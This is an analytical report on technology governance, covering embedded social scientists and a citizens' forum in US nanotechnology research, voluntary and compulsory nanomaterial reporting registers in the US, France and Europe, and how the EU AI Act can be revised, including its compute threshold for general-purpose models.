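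One early result fits the hypothesis. The center held a scenario workshop with a laboratory developing a table-top device to scan blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appear. Guston reports that the researchers changed the focus of their work as a result, but he does not describe the change.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

The most detailed evidence comes from studies led by Erik Fisher, who placed observers from the social sciences and humanities in working laboratories. *Midstream Modulation of Nanotechnology Research in an Academic Laboratory* (Fisher and Mahajan) describes an early trial in which an "embedded humanist" spent twelve weeks with three graduate engineers. The humanist tried only to make them aware that they could adjust their decisions in response to social concerns, and did not press for any particular change. One of the three altered several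 decisions. "Midstream modulation" refers to adjustments like these, which researchers make after a project is funded and before it has a product.

The center then coordinated a larger version, Socio-Technical Integration Research. Its core was 20 laboratory studies by ten doctoral students, each of whom joined two comparable laboratories in different places. *STIR*, Fisher and Guston's (2012) report to the National Science Foundation, describes how the student watches the laboratory at work and regularly asks researchers what considerations bear on a current decision and what the alternatives are. The student then shares observations with the group and records what changes. Some of the laboratories worked on genetics or synthetic biology rather than nanotechnology.

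Many scientists began by denying that they had any choices to discuss. "We don't really make decisions around here," one laboratory director told Shannon Conley, a political scientist. A member of the same study later finished one of the exercises with the words "I guess this really is a decision!" Fisher and Guston regard this shift as a precondition for changes in practice, and they describe several such changes:

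- Daan Schuurbiers asked critical questions about ethics and safety in a presentation to a laboratory, which set off an argument. Several people started wearing their lab coats again.
- Paul Ellwood worked with a researcher who was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. The researcher switched from the wet part of the cycle, where nothing stuck, to the dry part, where the results were revealing. The idea had come up in one of their sessions.
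- Bastien Miorin, a master's student associated with the project, raised the disposal of nanomaterials with an environmental engineering group. One researcher called the discussion a waste of time. Soon afterwards he stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste and called a meeting about whether to treat them as hazardous.
- Conley's first laboratory started a newsletter for patients.

These changes were real and happened quickly. The waste case is the most impressive, because nanomaterials could plausibly have escaped into the environment that way and the person involved had been hostile to the discussion. Others are weaker evidence, because one of the researchers who went back to wearing a lab coat had already been meaning to, and the detergent researcher had a good scientific reason to switch: the wet tests were finding nothing.

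The design makes it hard to say how much change the observers caused. Each student worked in both laboratories of a pair, so comparing the two could show how the approach fared in different settings but not what would have happened without it. Fisher and Guston also chose which stories to tell in their report to the project's funder, though they included some unflattering evidence. A year and a half after one of Schuurbiers's studies, the laboratory's director said that only some of the changes had lasted, and that a change lasted only if it was connected to what the graduate student wanted from the research.

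### The citizens' forum of 2008

Public deliberation, the other half of the hypothesis, had its largest trial in March 2008, when the center and North Carolina State University held a National Citizens' Technology Forum on the use of nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. The forum was modeled on the Danish consensus conference, in which a small panel of lay people studies a technical question and tries to agree on advice. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008) report in *National Citizens' Technology Forum* that 74 people took part at six sites from New Hampshire to California. The participants, who were each paid $500, read a 61-page briefing that experts had checked, met for a weekend, questioned specialists during nine two-hour online sessions, and met for a second weekend to write recommendations.

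All six groups doubted that regulation of these technologies would be effective. Some wanted a new agency and others a stronger Food and Drug Administration. Five groups wanted research money to go to treating disease before enhancing the healthy. The share of participants who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82 per cent beforehand to 66 per cent afterwards.

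These percentages come from a small, self-selected sample. *Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011) reports that more than 350 people applied, the organisers selected 89, and 85 came to the first meeting. Cobb could compare before-and-after answers for at most 73 of them, so the fall from 82 to 66 per cent is a net shift of about a dozen people. The organisers could not select at random because the applicants were so unlike the population. Only 9 per cent of the panel were Republicans, while 44 per cent were Democrats. Cobb found that participants learned about the subject and came to trust others more, but he was not convinced that a month-long forum is better than cheaper ways of informing people.

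In Denmark, a parliamentary board takes a panel's recommendations to parliament, but the American forum had nobody to deliver its recommendations to. Although its recruiters had told applicants that the purpose was to advise policymakers, *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a book chapter on the event, finds no formal or direct link between the forum's results and any policymaker's decisions.

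### Effects on researchers, regulators and the market

The center could have influenced what researchers did, what regulators did, and which products reached the market, but almost all the evidence is about researchers. It supports a modest version of the 2002 hypothesis, that structured conversation sometimes leads scientists to change how they work. There is much less evidence about whether conversation changes which research they pursue, which is what Guston and Sarewitz had predicted it would do. The diagnostic workshop and perhaps the detergent tests are examples of a change in research direction, but lab coats and waste disposal are matters of good laboratory housekeeping.

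The center also assessed itself mainly on this basis. CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period September 15, 2011 to September 14, 2012* (2012) lists "validating anticipatory governance as a richly generative strategic vision" as the center's major conceptual achievement. *An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering* (Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues, 2019), a later review co-written by Fisher and Guston, considers whether such work makes scientists and engineers more reflective and more responsive to social concerns. These are sensible goals for a research center, but assessing them does not measure whether anyone was safer.

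There is evidence of contact with regulators but none of influence on them. Guston lists dealings with the Environmental Protection Agency, the White House science office and other US bodies, as well as officials in Belgium, New Zealand, Australia and Japan. He does not name a rule that any of them changed. The city of Phoenix did get useful help with its long-term plan, but that has little to do with controlling nanomaterials. Miorin's waste case shows why the lack of a link to regulators mattered. The laboratory met to decide whether its nanomaterials were hazardous waste and could not settle the question. The researcher concluded that such discussions can expose gaps in policy, but it takes an agency to fill them. Meanwhile, agencies were using their own reporting schemes to try to learn what companies were making.

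The accounts of the laboratory studies do not cover what happened outside the laboratory, including whether any company withdrew, redesigned or delayed a product. The assessors also did not routinely measure workers' exposure to nanoparticles or the tonnage that factories produced. They tracked publications, opinions and conversations, which can reveal a concern early but cannot show whether a material is doing harm.

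### Whether the assessors were studying the wrong future

Guston acknowledged in 2010 that most nanotechnology products then on sale showed little sign of the revolution that people invoked to justify the spending. The center therefore wrote scenarios about more dramatic possibilities, such as enhanced human abilities, and used them to start discussions. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann considers this way of thinking a mistake.

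Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticises a pattern of argument that he found throughout the ethics of nanotechnology. One example is the claim that if engineers ever connect brains to machines, then we must protect people from having their minds read. The argument starts from a remote possibility and ends by demanding attention now, by which point the condition has been forgotten. Nordmann calls this speculative ethics. He objects that it passes off thought experiments as foresight and that ethical concern is a scarce resource, which people should not waste on incredible futures while existing technologies need scrutiny. By contrast, he considers the toxicity of nanoparticles a genuine problem.

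The center gave this objection some support by keeping human enhancement as a theme and dropping environmental health and safety. In its defence, other federal programmes were already studying the toxicity of nanomaterials, and few were consulting the public.

Nordmann examines anticipatory governance itself in a later paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*. He agrees that people should prepare for surprises, as firefighters do when they train for an aircraft hitting a nuclear plant. But firefighters prepare for accidents in the world they know. People in a world transformed by new technology would have different values, and Nordmann thinks it paternalistic to judge their technologies by our values. Looking too far ahead can also make people overlook present developments. He gives the example of fracking, an old idea that surprised energy policymakers because they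 expected the future to come from the latest science. He even objects to treating the Collingridge dilemma as a problem to solve, because the search for the right moment to intervene encourages the illusion that anyone can control history.

Guston replied that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future to concentrate on the present may help perpetuate present injustices. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) he also answered critics who thought that nanotechnology was too vague to govern, that the public knew too little to contribute, or that working so closely with scientists made the assessors complicit in their hubris. He wrote that anticipatory governance may not be a complete solution, but that it lets previously excluded people offer their own visions of the future. Nordmann's answer to the ostrich charge is that people can discuss an imagined world, and decide whether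 they would want it, without treating it as a forecast.

The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests, since both reject prediction and Nordmann explicitly accepts real-time assessment that does without it. A scenario workshop would satisfy him if participants treated the scenarios as proposals. Where they differ, Nordmann's rule seems too strict. He lists quantum computers among things that exist only as hopes and promises, yet "if someone builds a large one, it will break today's encryption" was a sound reason to act long before anyone could build one. Mathematicians had already shown how the harm would occur, and the messages at risk already existed. Mind-reading machines had no comparable evidence behind them in 2007. It would be better to ask how well people understand how a harm would occur than whether the technology exists yet.

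### Influence without authority

Even a critic who accepts all of Guston's philosophy can object that his assessors had no power. They could not stop a grant, and companies did not have to admit them or listen to them. Guston replies, in part, that governance is wider than government. It includes options between going ahead with a technology and banning it, such as licences, liability, standards, codes of conduct and public protest, and he counts the laboratory as a site of governance too. He also says that the center's job was to show that such methods could work, and that others would have to bring them into general use. But he could not say who would run a citizens' forum meant to influence policy directly.

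Guston hoped that universities might change as they had after 1980, when the Bayh-Dole Act gave them a reason to commercialise publicly funded research by letting them profit from the patents. Anticipatory governance offered no comparable reward, and he listed finding one, along with the political support for it, among the unsolved challenges. Without a reward or a legal duty, the method depends on scientists' goodwill. That may be enough when acting on a concern costs almost nothing, as with the waste bin, but probably not when the concern threatens a product in which a company has invested heavily.

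Funding for the two centers ended in 2015, after they had received more than $23 million in total. In July 2024 the federal National Nanotechnology Coordination Office invited ten social scientists to a workshop on how their work might contribute to a field that was by then mature. *Responsible Development, Social Science, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI)* (2024), the office's workshop summary, observes that market forces primarily determine the path of innovation in the United States. It also suggests that funders could experiment with requiring or rewarding the inclusion of social scientists in technical projects, much as Guston and Sarewitz had proposed 22 years earlier.

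## Reporting rules for nanomaterials, from voluntary schemes to law

While Arizona State's social scientists were talking to laboratory researchers, companies were already selling nanomaterials, and regulators did not know which ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) that it knew of no comprehensive database of these materials.

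US chemicals law made the problem worse. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency before it starts making a new chemical, but whether a chemical is new depends on its molecular identity, not its size. Carbon nanotubes counted as new because their atoms are arranged differently from those in graphite, but 10-nanometre particles of titanium dioxide did not, because the ordinary white pigment was already on the agency's inventory. A company could therefore start selling a nanoscale version of an existing chemical without notifying the agency.

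### The invitation to report

EPA held its first public meeting on a voluntary scheme in June 2005. That November, an advisory committee backed the scheme and recommended that the agency also begin work on compulsory reporting. After two more years of drafts and consultations, the agency launched the scheme on 28 January 2008 without a compulsory rule, although several people had asked for one, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008).

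The scheme had two parts. In the basic part, companies had six months to send in what they already knew about a material, including its properties, uses and hazards, how workers might be exposed to it, and the company's precautions. They did not have to run tests or complete the whole form. In the in-depth part, companies would pay for new tests on representative materials, under a plan they drew up with the agency. Officials approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations to encourage interest.

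Sixteen companies and associations met the six-month target, reporting on 91 materials. The totals had risen to 29 participants and 123 materials by 8 December 2008. Four companies had joined the in-depth part, offering carbon nanotubes and a carbon nanoparticle. Most submissions described the material and its uses, but very few included a study of its toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment.

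EPA concluded that the programme "can be considered successful", mainly because the agency had learned more in under a year than it otherwise would have. That conclusion has some basis, since the programme helped officials find several companies that should have filed new-chemical notices for nanotubes or fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), which led to some enforcement of existing law. But EPA also estimated that about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale had gone unreported, and said that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

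Britain had already tried something similar with even less success. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) ran a voluntary scheme from September 2006 to September 2008. *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008) recorded nine submissions by May 2008, none of them from the latest quarter. By then the department was paying for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies. The scheme ended with eleven submissions, nine from industry and two from universities (CSEP Library, 2009), fewer than the 37 responses from organisations and individuals to the consultation on it (Defra, 2009).

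Few companies took part because volunteering took staff time, risked exposing trade secrets and could give the regulator grounds to restrict their products, while competitors that stayed away lost nothing. EPA had studied the foreign schemes and concluded that they needed deadlines, outreach and confidentiality. It provided all three, but most companies still did not volunteer. Voluntary commitments by AI companies have to overcome similar incentives.

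### How many materials were missing

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a US campaign group, accused the agency of having "squandered precious time". In *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), EDF said the submissions represented less than 10 per cent of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials likely to be in commercial production. Its senior scientist Richard Denison, who had sat on the advisory committee, put the number of such materials at more than 1,600 in his blog post *Nano Confessions*, then corrected it to more than 1,800.

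EPA's interim report does not contain such a total. The agency compared the submissions with two catalogues. The Nanowerk database of materials for sale had 1,332 relevant entries, and an inventory of consumer products kept by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, had 566. Denison's corrected figure presumably comes from adding these to get 1,898. But the sum is not a count of distinct materials on the market, because two products containing the same nanosilver count twice and Nanowerk does not separate commercial materials from those sold only for research. The agency also removed new chemicals such as carbon nanotubes from the 1,332, although some of the 123 submissions concerned them. "More than 1,000" is the safer figure, and it fits the agency's estimate that 90 per cent were missing.

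Counting the underlying chemicals avoids some of these problems. EPA found 234 existing chemicals in production at the nanoscale, and 34 of them appeared in the submissions. That is about 15 per cent, or the one-seventh that EDF reported, although Denison's post gives the total as 238. Of the 91 chemicals that looked commercially important, 28 appeared in the submissions, but companies reported commercial production for only 15. So EDF was careless with its totals but right that the programme had missed most of the market.

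### Three compulsory schemes

France was the first of these jurisdictions to make reporting compulsory. The idea came from the Grenelle, a national consultation on the environment held from September to December 2007, according to the *Procès-verbal du CES AP 2024-2028* (2025) of ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational safety. Parliament passed the law in July 2010, and the register, R-Nano, opened in January 2013.

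Anyone who makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year in France must declare it annually. The declaration covers the material's identity, quantity and uses, and the professional customers who bought it. Suppliers can pass their declaration number down the supply chain, which lets customers know that a product contains nanomaterials and helps officials trace those materials. The law also allows the authorities to demand data on toxicity and exposure.

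Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that more than 930 declarants had filed 3,409 declarations by June 2013. Each French declaration is one company's report on one substance, and distributors have to file too, so the number of different substances is a fairer comparison with the American figures. The first French round identified between 243 and 422 categories, while the submissions to EPA's voluntary programme covered 58 chemicals. Even the lower French figure is about four times the American one, although the French economy is much smaller.

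In the United States, EPA proposed a compulsory rule in April 2015, more than six years after its interim report. EPA (2017) published the final version in January 2017, and it took effect that August. Companies had a year to report each nanoscale form of an existing chemical that they had recently made or processed. They must report a new form at least 135 days before they start production or, if they decide to make it less than 135 days before production, within 30 days of that decision.

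*Chemical substances manufactured or processed at the nanoscale*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires companies to disclose production volumes, manufacturing methods, the number of workers exposed, releases to the environment, protective measures and any existing evidence of health effects. Companies report each form of a substance only once and do not have to run new tests. Companies with annual sales below $11 million are exempt, which probably excludes many of the start-ups that develop unusual materials.

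The European Union relied on REACH, its general law on chemicals. Since January 2020, companies registering a substance under REACH have had to describe its nanoscale forms separately, including their size, shape and surface, and provide safety information that covers them. This is a stronger duty than the French or American one, because a company may have to produce new test data to keep selling. But companies only have to register a substance if they make or import at least one tonne of it a year. In France, 72 per cent of the declarations of production or imports are for less than that, so REACH does not cover those materials unless the company handles enough of the same substance in other forms to bring the total to one tonne.

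### What the registers have taught regulators

R-Nano now gives France a fairly good picture of the bulk market. The French government's annual report, *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026), counts 9,799 declarations in 2025, covering about 340,000 tonnes made or imported the year before. Silica and carbon black (a fine soot that strengthens tyres) make up about 95 per cent of French production. Public health bodies have requested data from the register at least 28 times, for instance to study building workers' exposure to titanium dioxide. Pesticides and related products account for more than half of the declared product types. ANSES examined these declarations and found that they almost always concerned ingredients other than the active one.

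The data are much worse on the properties that matter for toxicity. ANSES reviewed 10,097 declarations from 2022 for its *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026). More than a quarter gave no value for surface area, and another quarter gave values that made no sense. ANSES questioned whether the companies had declared these values sincerely. The ministry has since made more fields compulsory, but this doesn't ensure that the values companies enter are accurate.

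After thirteen rounds of declarations, the French authorities know roughly how much silica is in circulation, but they have never used their power to demand toxicity and exposure data from any declarant.

The American rule has produced much less information. When it came up for renewal in 2024, EPA counted 27 submissions in the period under review and cut its paperwork estimate, almost entirely because the earlier estimate had used the expected number of submissions rather than the actual number. The deadline for existing materials had passed in 2018, so the 27 probably cover only new forms of nanomaterials. Even so, 27 is low for a country with a large nanotechnology industry. The rule and its exemptions were still in force in August 2026.

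In France, mandatory reporting clearly brought in more companies than voluntary reporting did, but the American results suggest that the design of the requirement also matters. The French requirement recurs every year, starts at 100 grams and covers distributors, while the American one applies once and exempts small companies. No evidence published under any of these schemes shows that a manufacturer redesigned or withdrew a nanomaterial because of what it had to report.

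### From first concern to binding duty

| Jurisdiction | First official step | Binding duty in effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | National consultation, September 2007 | January 2013 | 5 years 4 months |
| United States | EPA public meeting, June 2005 | August 2017 | 12 years 2 months |
| Britain | Report by the national academies for the government, July 2004 | January 2020, through EU law | 15 years 6 months |
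| European Union | European Commission strategy, May 2004 | January 2020 | 15 years 8 months |

The starting dates are debatable, since French officials and scientists had taken an interest in nanomaterials before 2007. But France would still have been fastest, at under nine years, if every count started in May 2004. The table also leaves out earlier duties, such as the American notices for new chemicals and the general requirements of REACH.

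A lack of knowledge explains some of the delay. Defra wrote that very little evidence existed on the risks of engineered nanomaterials, which made it hard to tell whether existing controls covered them or what extra measures might be needed. Toxicologists also lacked agreed test methods, which EPA's *Fact Sheet* still lists as an uncertainty.

EPA's limited legal powers made it harder to fill this gap in knowledge. Until Congress reformed the law in 2016, the agency could order a company to test a chemical only after finding that it might present an unreasonable risk, or that production was large enough to cause substantial exposure or release, so it needed some evidence before it could require more. EPA had a separate power to collect information that companies already held. Industry groups argued that this power was narrow too, but the agency rejected that argument in the final rule.

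Neither explanation accounts for what happened in the United States after January 2009. By then the agency had published its own evidence that most companies would not volunteer information, and the rule it was considering required only existing information, yet the rule took another eight years and seven months to take effect. That period made up 70 per cent of the whole feedback delay, so most of the delay was in decision rather than detection. EDF (2017) blames opposition from industry and from other parts of the federal government at every step. EDF was a party to the dispute, but its account fits the timing better than scientific uncertainty does.

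France did roughly what advocates of early legal authority recommend, and its register was operating years before the others. But this did not lead officials to use the rest of their powers.

### What counts as a nanomaterial

Regulators also had to decide which materials to cover. Nearly everyone accepts a range of 1 to 100 nanometres, but real powders contain particles of many sizes, so a legal definition has to say what share must fall within the range. The French register follows the definition the European Commission recommended in 2011, which generally requires at least half of the particles, by number, to be in the range. The American rule exempts a material if less than 1 per cent of it, by weight, is in the range.

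The two tests can produce opposite results. Suppose nine out of every ten particles in a powder are 50 nanometres across and the tenth is 500. The large particle is ten times as wide, so it weighs 1,000 times as much. Small particles make up 90 per cent of the powder by number but only 0.9 per cent (9/1,009) by weight. A company would have to declare the powder in France but not in the United States.

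The American rule adds a test of purpose. It covers a material only if the company makes it at that size partly to obtain properties that other sizes lack, which leaves the company to judge its own motives. A modified material needs a new report if it has a new shape or coating. A change in size counts only if it results from a change in the manufacturing process, shifts the average size by more than seven standard deviations and comes with a similarly large change in another property, such as surface area. If the average were 50 nanometres with a standard deviation of 3, it would have to move by more than 21 nanometres. Because this trigger is based on a measured value, companies know exactly how far they can go without having to report again.

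Revising a definition can also weaken a register. In 2018 the Commission promised to update its definition to reflect scientific progress, and it published the update in 2022. The new recommendation covers only solid particles, excludes single molecules and removes the option of setting the threshold below half. In 2025 French ministries asked ANSES what would happen if R-Nano adopted it. ANSES calculated that at least 90 per cent of declarations and 97 per cent of the tonnage would remain in the register. Most of the doubtful cases were pigments in liquids, for which the data were too poor to decide. But the materials that might drop out also included newer and more complex ones that the register is meant to capture, such as liposomes (tiny fatty capsules that can carry drugs) and some polymers.

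ANSES also worried about the requirement that particles be "identifiable" within a clump, because the recommendation does not specify who must be able to identify them or with what instrument. Silica particles are hard to tell apart once fused, so a company could argue that its silica no longer counted as a nanomaterial. Silica makes up about half of French nanomaterial production.

### Whether the delay did any harm

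The delay arguably did little harm. Delay is harmful when use of a technology is growing fast, but French use of nanomaterials has not grown by weight. Companies declared about 397,000 tonnes in 2014 and 340,000 in 2025. Most of this was silica and carbon black, which factories had handled for decades before anyone called them nanomaterials.

Regulators oversaw the more worrying substances even while they argued about reporting. EPA has reviewed more than 160 new-chemical notices for nanomaterials, including carbon nanotubes, since 2005. By the time of its interim report, it had responded to some notices by restricting uses, limiting releases or requiring gloves and respirators. These measures changed what companies did years before the reporting rule. No one has documented an epidemic among nanomaterial workers comparable to the one that asbestos caused.

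However, long use does not prove safety. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies both carbon black and titanium dioxide as possibly carcinogenic to humans, largely because rats that inhaled them developed tumours. Tonnage is also a poor measure of novelty, since a new material may be potent in small amounts. The share of French declarations reporting production or imports below 100 kilograms rose from 40 per cent in 2022 to 49 per cent in 2025, so a growing part of the activity adds little to the total tonnage.

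No epidemic linked to nanomaterials is known, but this offers limited reassurance because nobody has been in a position to detect one. Asbestos diseases typically take decades to appear, and many nanotube factories are younger than that. France set up a programme, EpiNano, to follow the health of workers who handle nanomaterials. Chami, Delabre and colleagues (2025), in *Report on the EpiNano National Program*, explain that the public health agency, Santé publique France, has discontinued it in its current form because the logistics and data collection proved too difficult for it to meet its aims. The agency still cannot say how many workers are exposed.

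## The European Union's AI Act, a law written to be revised

French officials have never used their power to demand toxicity data on nanomaterials. The European Union's AI Act gives officials much more scope to change the rules. Its drafters expected parts of the law to go out of date, so they gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, several ways to revise it without new legislation and set dates for some of the reviews. The Act entered into force in August 2024, so by December 2026 the Commission had had more than two years to use these powers.

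### Sorting AI by its purpose

The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, describes the four levels of risk in the finished version. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting CVs, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. With some other systems, people must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and the rest face almost no new rules. The drafters expected these categories to last because they are based on uses, not techniques.

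In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose level of risk depended on what each user asked it to do. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, argues in a 2026 study that this made the draft AI Act incoherent. The draft assumed that every system had a purpose, and even the most flexible interpretation could not supply one for a model with thousands of uses.

The European Parliament responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which applies to the model regardless of how it is used. Companies that offer such a model in the EU must adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training material. The most advanced models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), their makers must also evaluate them, test them with deliberate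 attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the models against theft. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted the Act with this chapter in June 2024.

### Whether the repair depended on luck

Schrepel believes the repair succeeded only because the Act was still a draft. He argues that if the Parliament and the Council had adopted it before November 2022, its structure would have been fixed before general-purpose models became commercially important.

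This is partly right. The Commission cannot add a chapter to a finished law on its own. It would have had to propose an amending law and wait for the Parliament and the Council to negotiate it, whereas in 2022 the negotiations were already open. But "only" is too strong, because the EU amended the finished Act in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force and added two bans.

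The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly legislators can act. Much of the Omnibus postpones duties, which is easier than inventing a new category of regulation, and the negotiators had a hard deadline. The general-purpose chapter took about 18 months from the release of ChatGPT to adoption, even though the Act was already under negotiation. A similar change to a finished law would probably have come a year or so later. That delay matters a great deal in AI, but it is not the permanent rigidity that Schrepel describes.

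### Who can change what

The Commission exercises its delegated powers through measures called delegated acts. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object to each act, and either can extend that period by another three months. The power to make most of these acts runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either institution opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

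| Means of revision | Who can act | Trigger | What still needs new legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review of the banned and high-risk lists | Commission, which reports to Parliament and Council | A date | Any change to the bans |
| Delegated acts on the high-risk list | Commission, subject to a veto | Its own judgement of the risk | Whole new areas of use, the definition of AI, starting dates |
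| Compute threshold for general-purpose models | Commission, subject to a veto | "When necessary" | The duties that follow from crossing it |
| Codes of practice | AI Office, with companies and outside experts | None fixed | Duties beyond those in the Act |
| Sandboxes | National authorities, and the AI Office for some systems | A company asks to take part | Lasting changes outside the delegated powers |
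| AI Board | National governments' representatives, who advise | None needed | A power to make changes itself |

The yearly review has the clearest trigger. Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also consider whether the high-risk list needs new areas. The first yearly review was due in August 2025, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission had missed the date. The Council received the European Commission's *Rapport adopté en application de l'article 112, paragraphe 1* (2026) on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late and about ten weeks before the next one was due. Even when a review is on time, the Commission is only obliged to report its findings.

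The AI Office monitors general-purpose models and enforces the rules on them. As *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* points out, the Office is part of the Commission and has no legal autonomy, so although it collects the evidence, it cannot revise the Act independently. The AI Board can recommend changes to both lists, but the Commission decides whether to make them. A panel of scientists and an Advisory Forum of companies and civil society groups also give advice.

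These bodies do watch the technology. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that at meetings in November 2026, the AI Office briefed the Forum on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, and the Board heard a similar update. But this was only the Forum's second meeting, 27 months after the Act entered into force, and the Forum was still adopting its rules of procedure.

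### The code of practice and the sandboxes

The code of practice for general-purpose models is the easiest part of the system to revise, because it is not law. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act's chapter on these models. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties took effect. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while its chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models pose systemic risk. Most of the leading developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

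The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, which should make revision quicker. The European Parliament and Council justify the change by noting that the codes have limited legal effect and that following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The EU can therefore update the code easily partly because it is not binding. A company that rejects the code must still satisfy the Act, but can propose its own way of doing so.

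Sandboxes, in which companies test their systems under a plan agreed with an authority, are supposed to supply practical evidence. Britain's financial regulator launched the first regulatory sandbox in 2016 and more than 70 jurisdictions followed, but *The Bathtub* identifies the AI Act as the first law to require member states to set them up. The paper also reports that companies fear taking part will not protect them from penalties under other laws, such as the rules on medical devices.

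Every member state must have at least one sandbox, on its own or jointly with others. The Omnibus moved the deadline to August 2027 and allowed the AI Office to open one at EU level, with priority for smaller companies. National authorities must report on their sandboxes every year, but the Commission doesn't have to change any rule in response to the results. Governments were already sharing information about sandboxes at the Board's November meeting. The best evidence on whether sandboxes work comes from elsewhere, including medical AI.

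### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Engineers often estimate this figure for a language model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters it would need 1.08 × 10²⁵ and fall just over. A company can do this calculation before training starts, which makes compute convenient to regulate, but it measures the effort that went into a model and not what the model can do.

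Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because more companies can afford to train models that exceed it, including models that are no longer exceptional. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build capable models with less compute. If they halved the compute required every year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take only 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026, well below the threshold.

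Raising the threshold would exclude more of the unexceptional models but also miss more of the efficient ones. Lowering it would do the reverse, so no single value can solve both problems. The Act has a separate remedy for each. Companies whose models exceed the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the models' capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Under Article 51(1), the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Both remedies require officials to examine models one at a time.

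The Commission has been slow to act on the threshold, despite having clear authority. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but places the criteria for systemic risk among the work it would set aside. By April, experts and several governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Omnibus left the threshold unchanged. A delegated act can take effect about three months after the Commission sends it to the Parliament and the Council, so most of this delay was in the Commission's own decision-making. The Act's phrase "when necessary" sets no deadline for the Commission and no measurement that would oblige it to act.

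The Commission has a good reason to hesitate, since companies planning expensive training runs want predictable rules. But announcing in advance how the threshold will move would serve that need better than leaving everyone to guess.

### Eight laws and fourteen criteria

Schrepel's study compares the AI Act with seven other EU digital laws adopted from 2022 to 2024. They cover online platforms, data sharing, computer chips, cybersecurity and the resilience of financial firms' computer systems. Schrepel read each law for 14 features that would help regulators adapt it, in four groups:

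- Monitoring: a duty on regulators to collect data, a live supply of data from companies, and formats that computers can process.
- Triggers: defined indicators, review dates, and whether a review is compulsory.
- Revision: the legal procedure, the subjects that the Commission can handle itself, the provisions open to change, and whether rules can become looser as well as stricter.
- Learning: a body with the job of proposing changes, the range of people who can start a revision, consultation of outsiders, and an assessment of likely effects.

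Most of the eight laws require regulators to collect some data on how the rules are working, and nearly all schedule reviews, typically every three to five years. But few define indicators that would show when a change is needed, and most assign no body to turn experience into proposals. Under all eight, only the Commission can formally begin a revision.

Schrepel considers the AI Act's institutions for learning unusually strong, because the Board can suggest amendments to both lists, and its arrangements for consulting outsiders the fullest. The Act requires a review of the lists every year and of broader matters every four years. It also specifies what reviewers should examine, including the resources of national authorities, the penalties they impose, and the number of small companies entering the market. Only the law on chips has comparably detailed indicators.

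The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, is the only one of the eight that comes close to real-time monitoring. It gives regulators direct access to the largest platforms' data and requires platforms to submit their decisions to restrict users' content to a machine-readable database. Schrepel does not really explain why this law is the exception, but its subject matter is probably a large part of the reason. Platforms already record posts, advertisements and removals as they happen, and the strictest duties fall on a few very large services. Under the AI Act, regulators rely mainly on documents and reports of past incidents.

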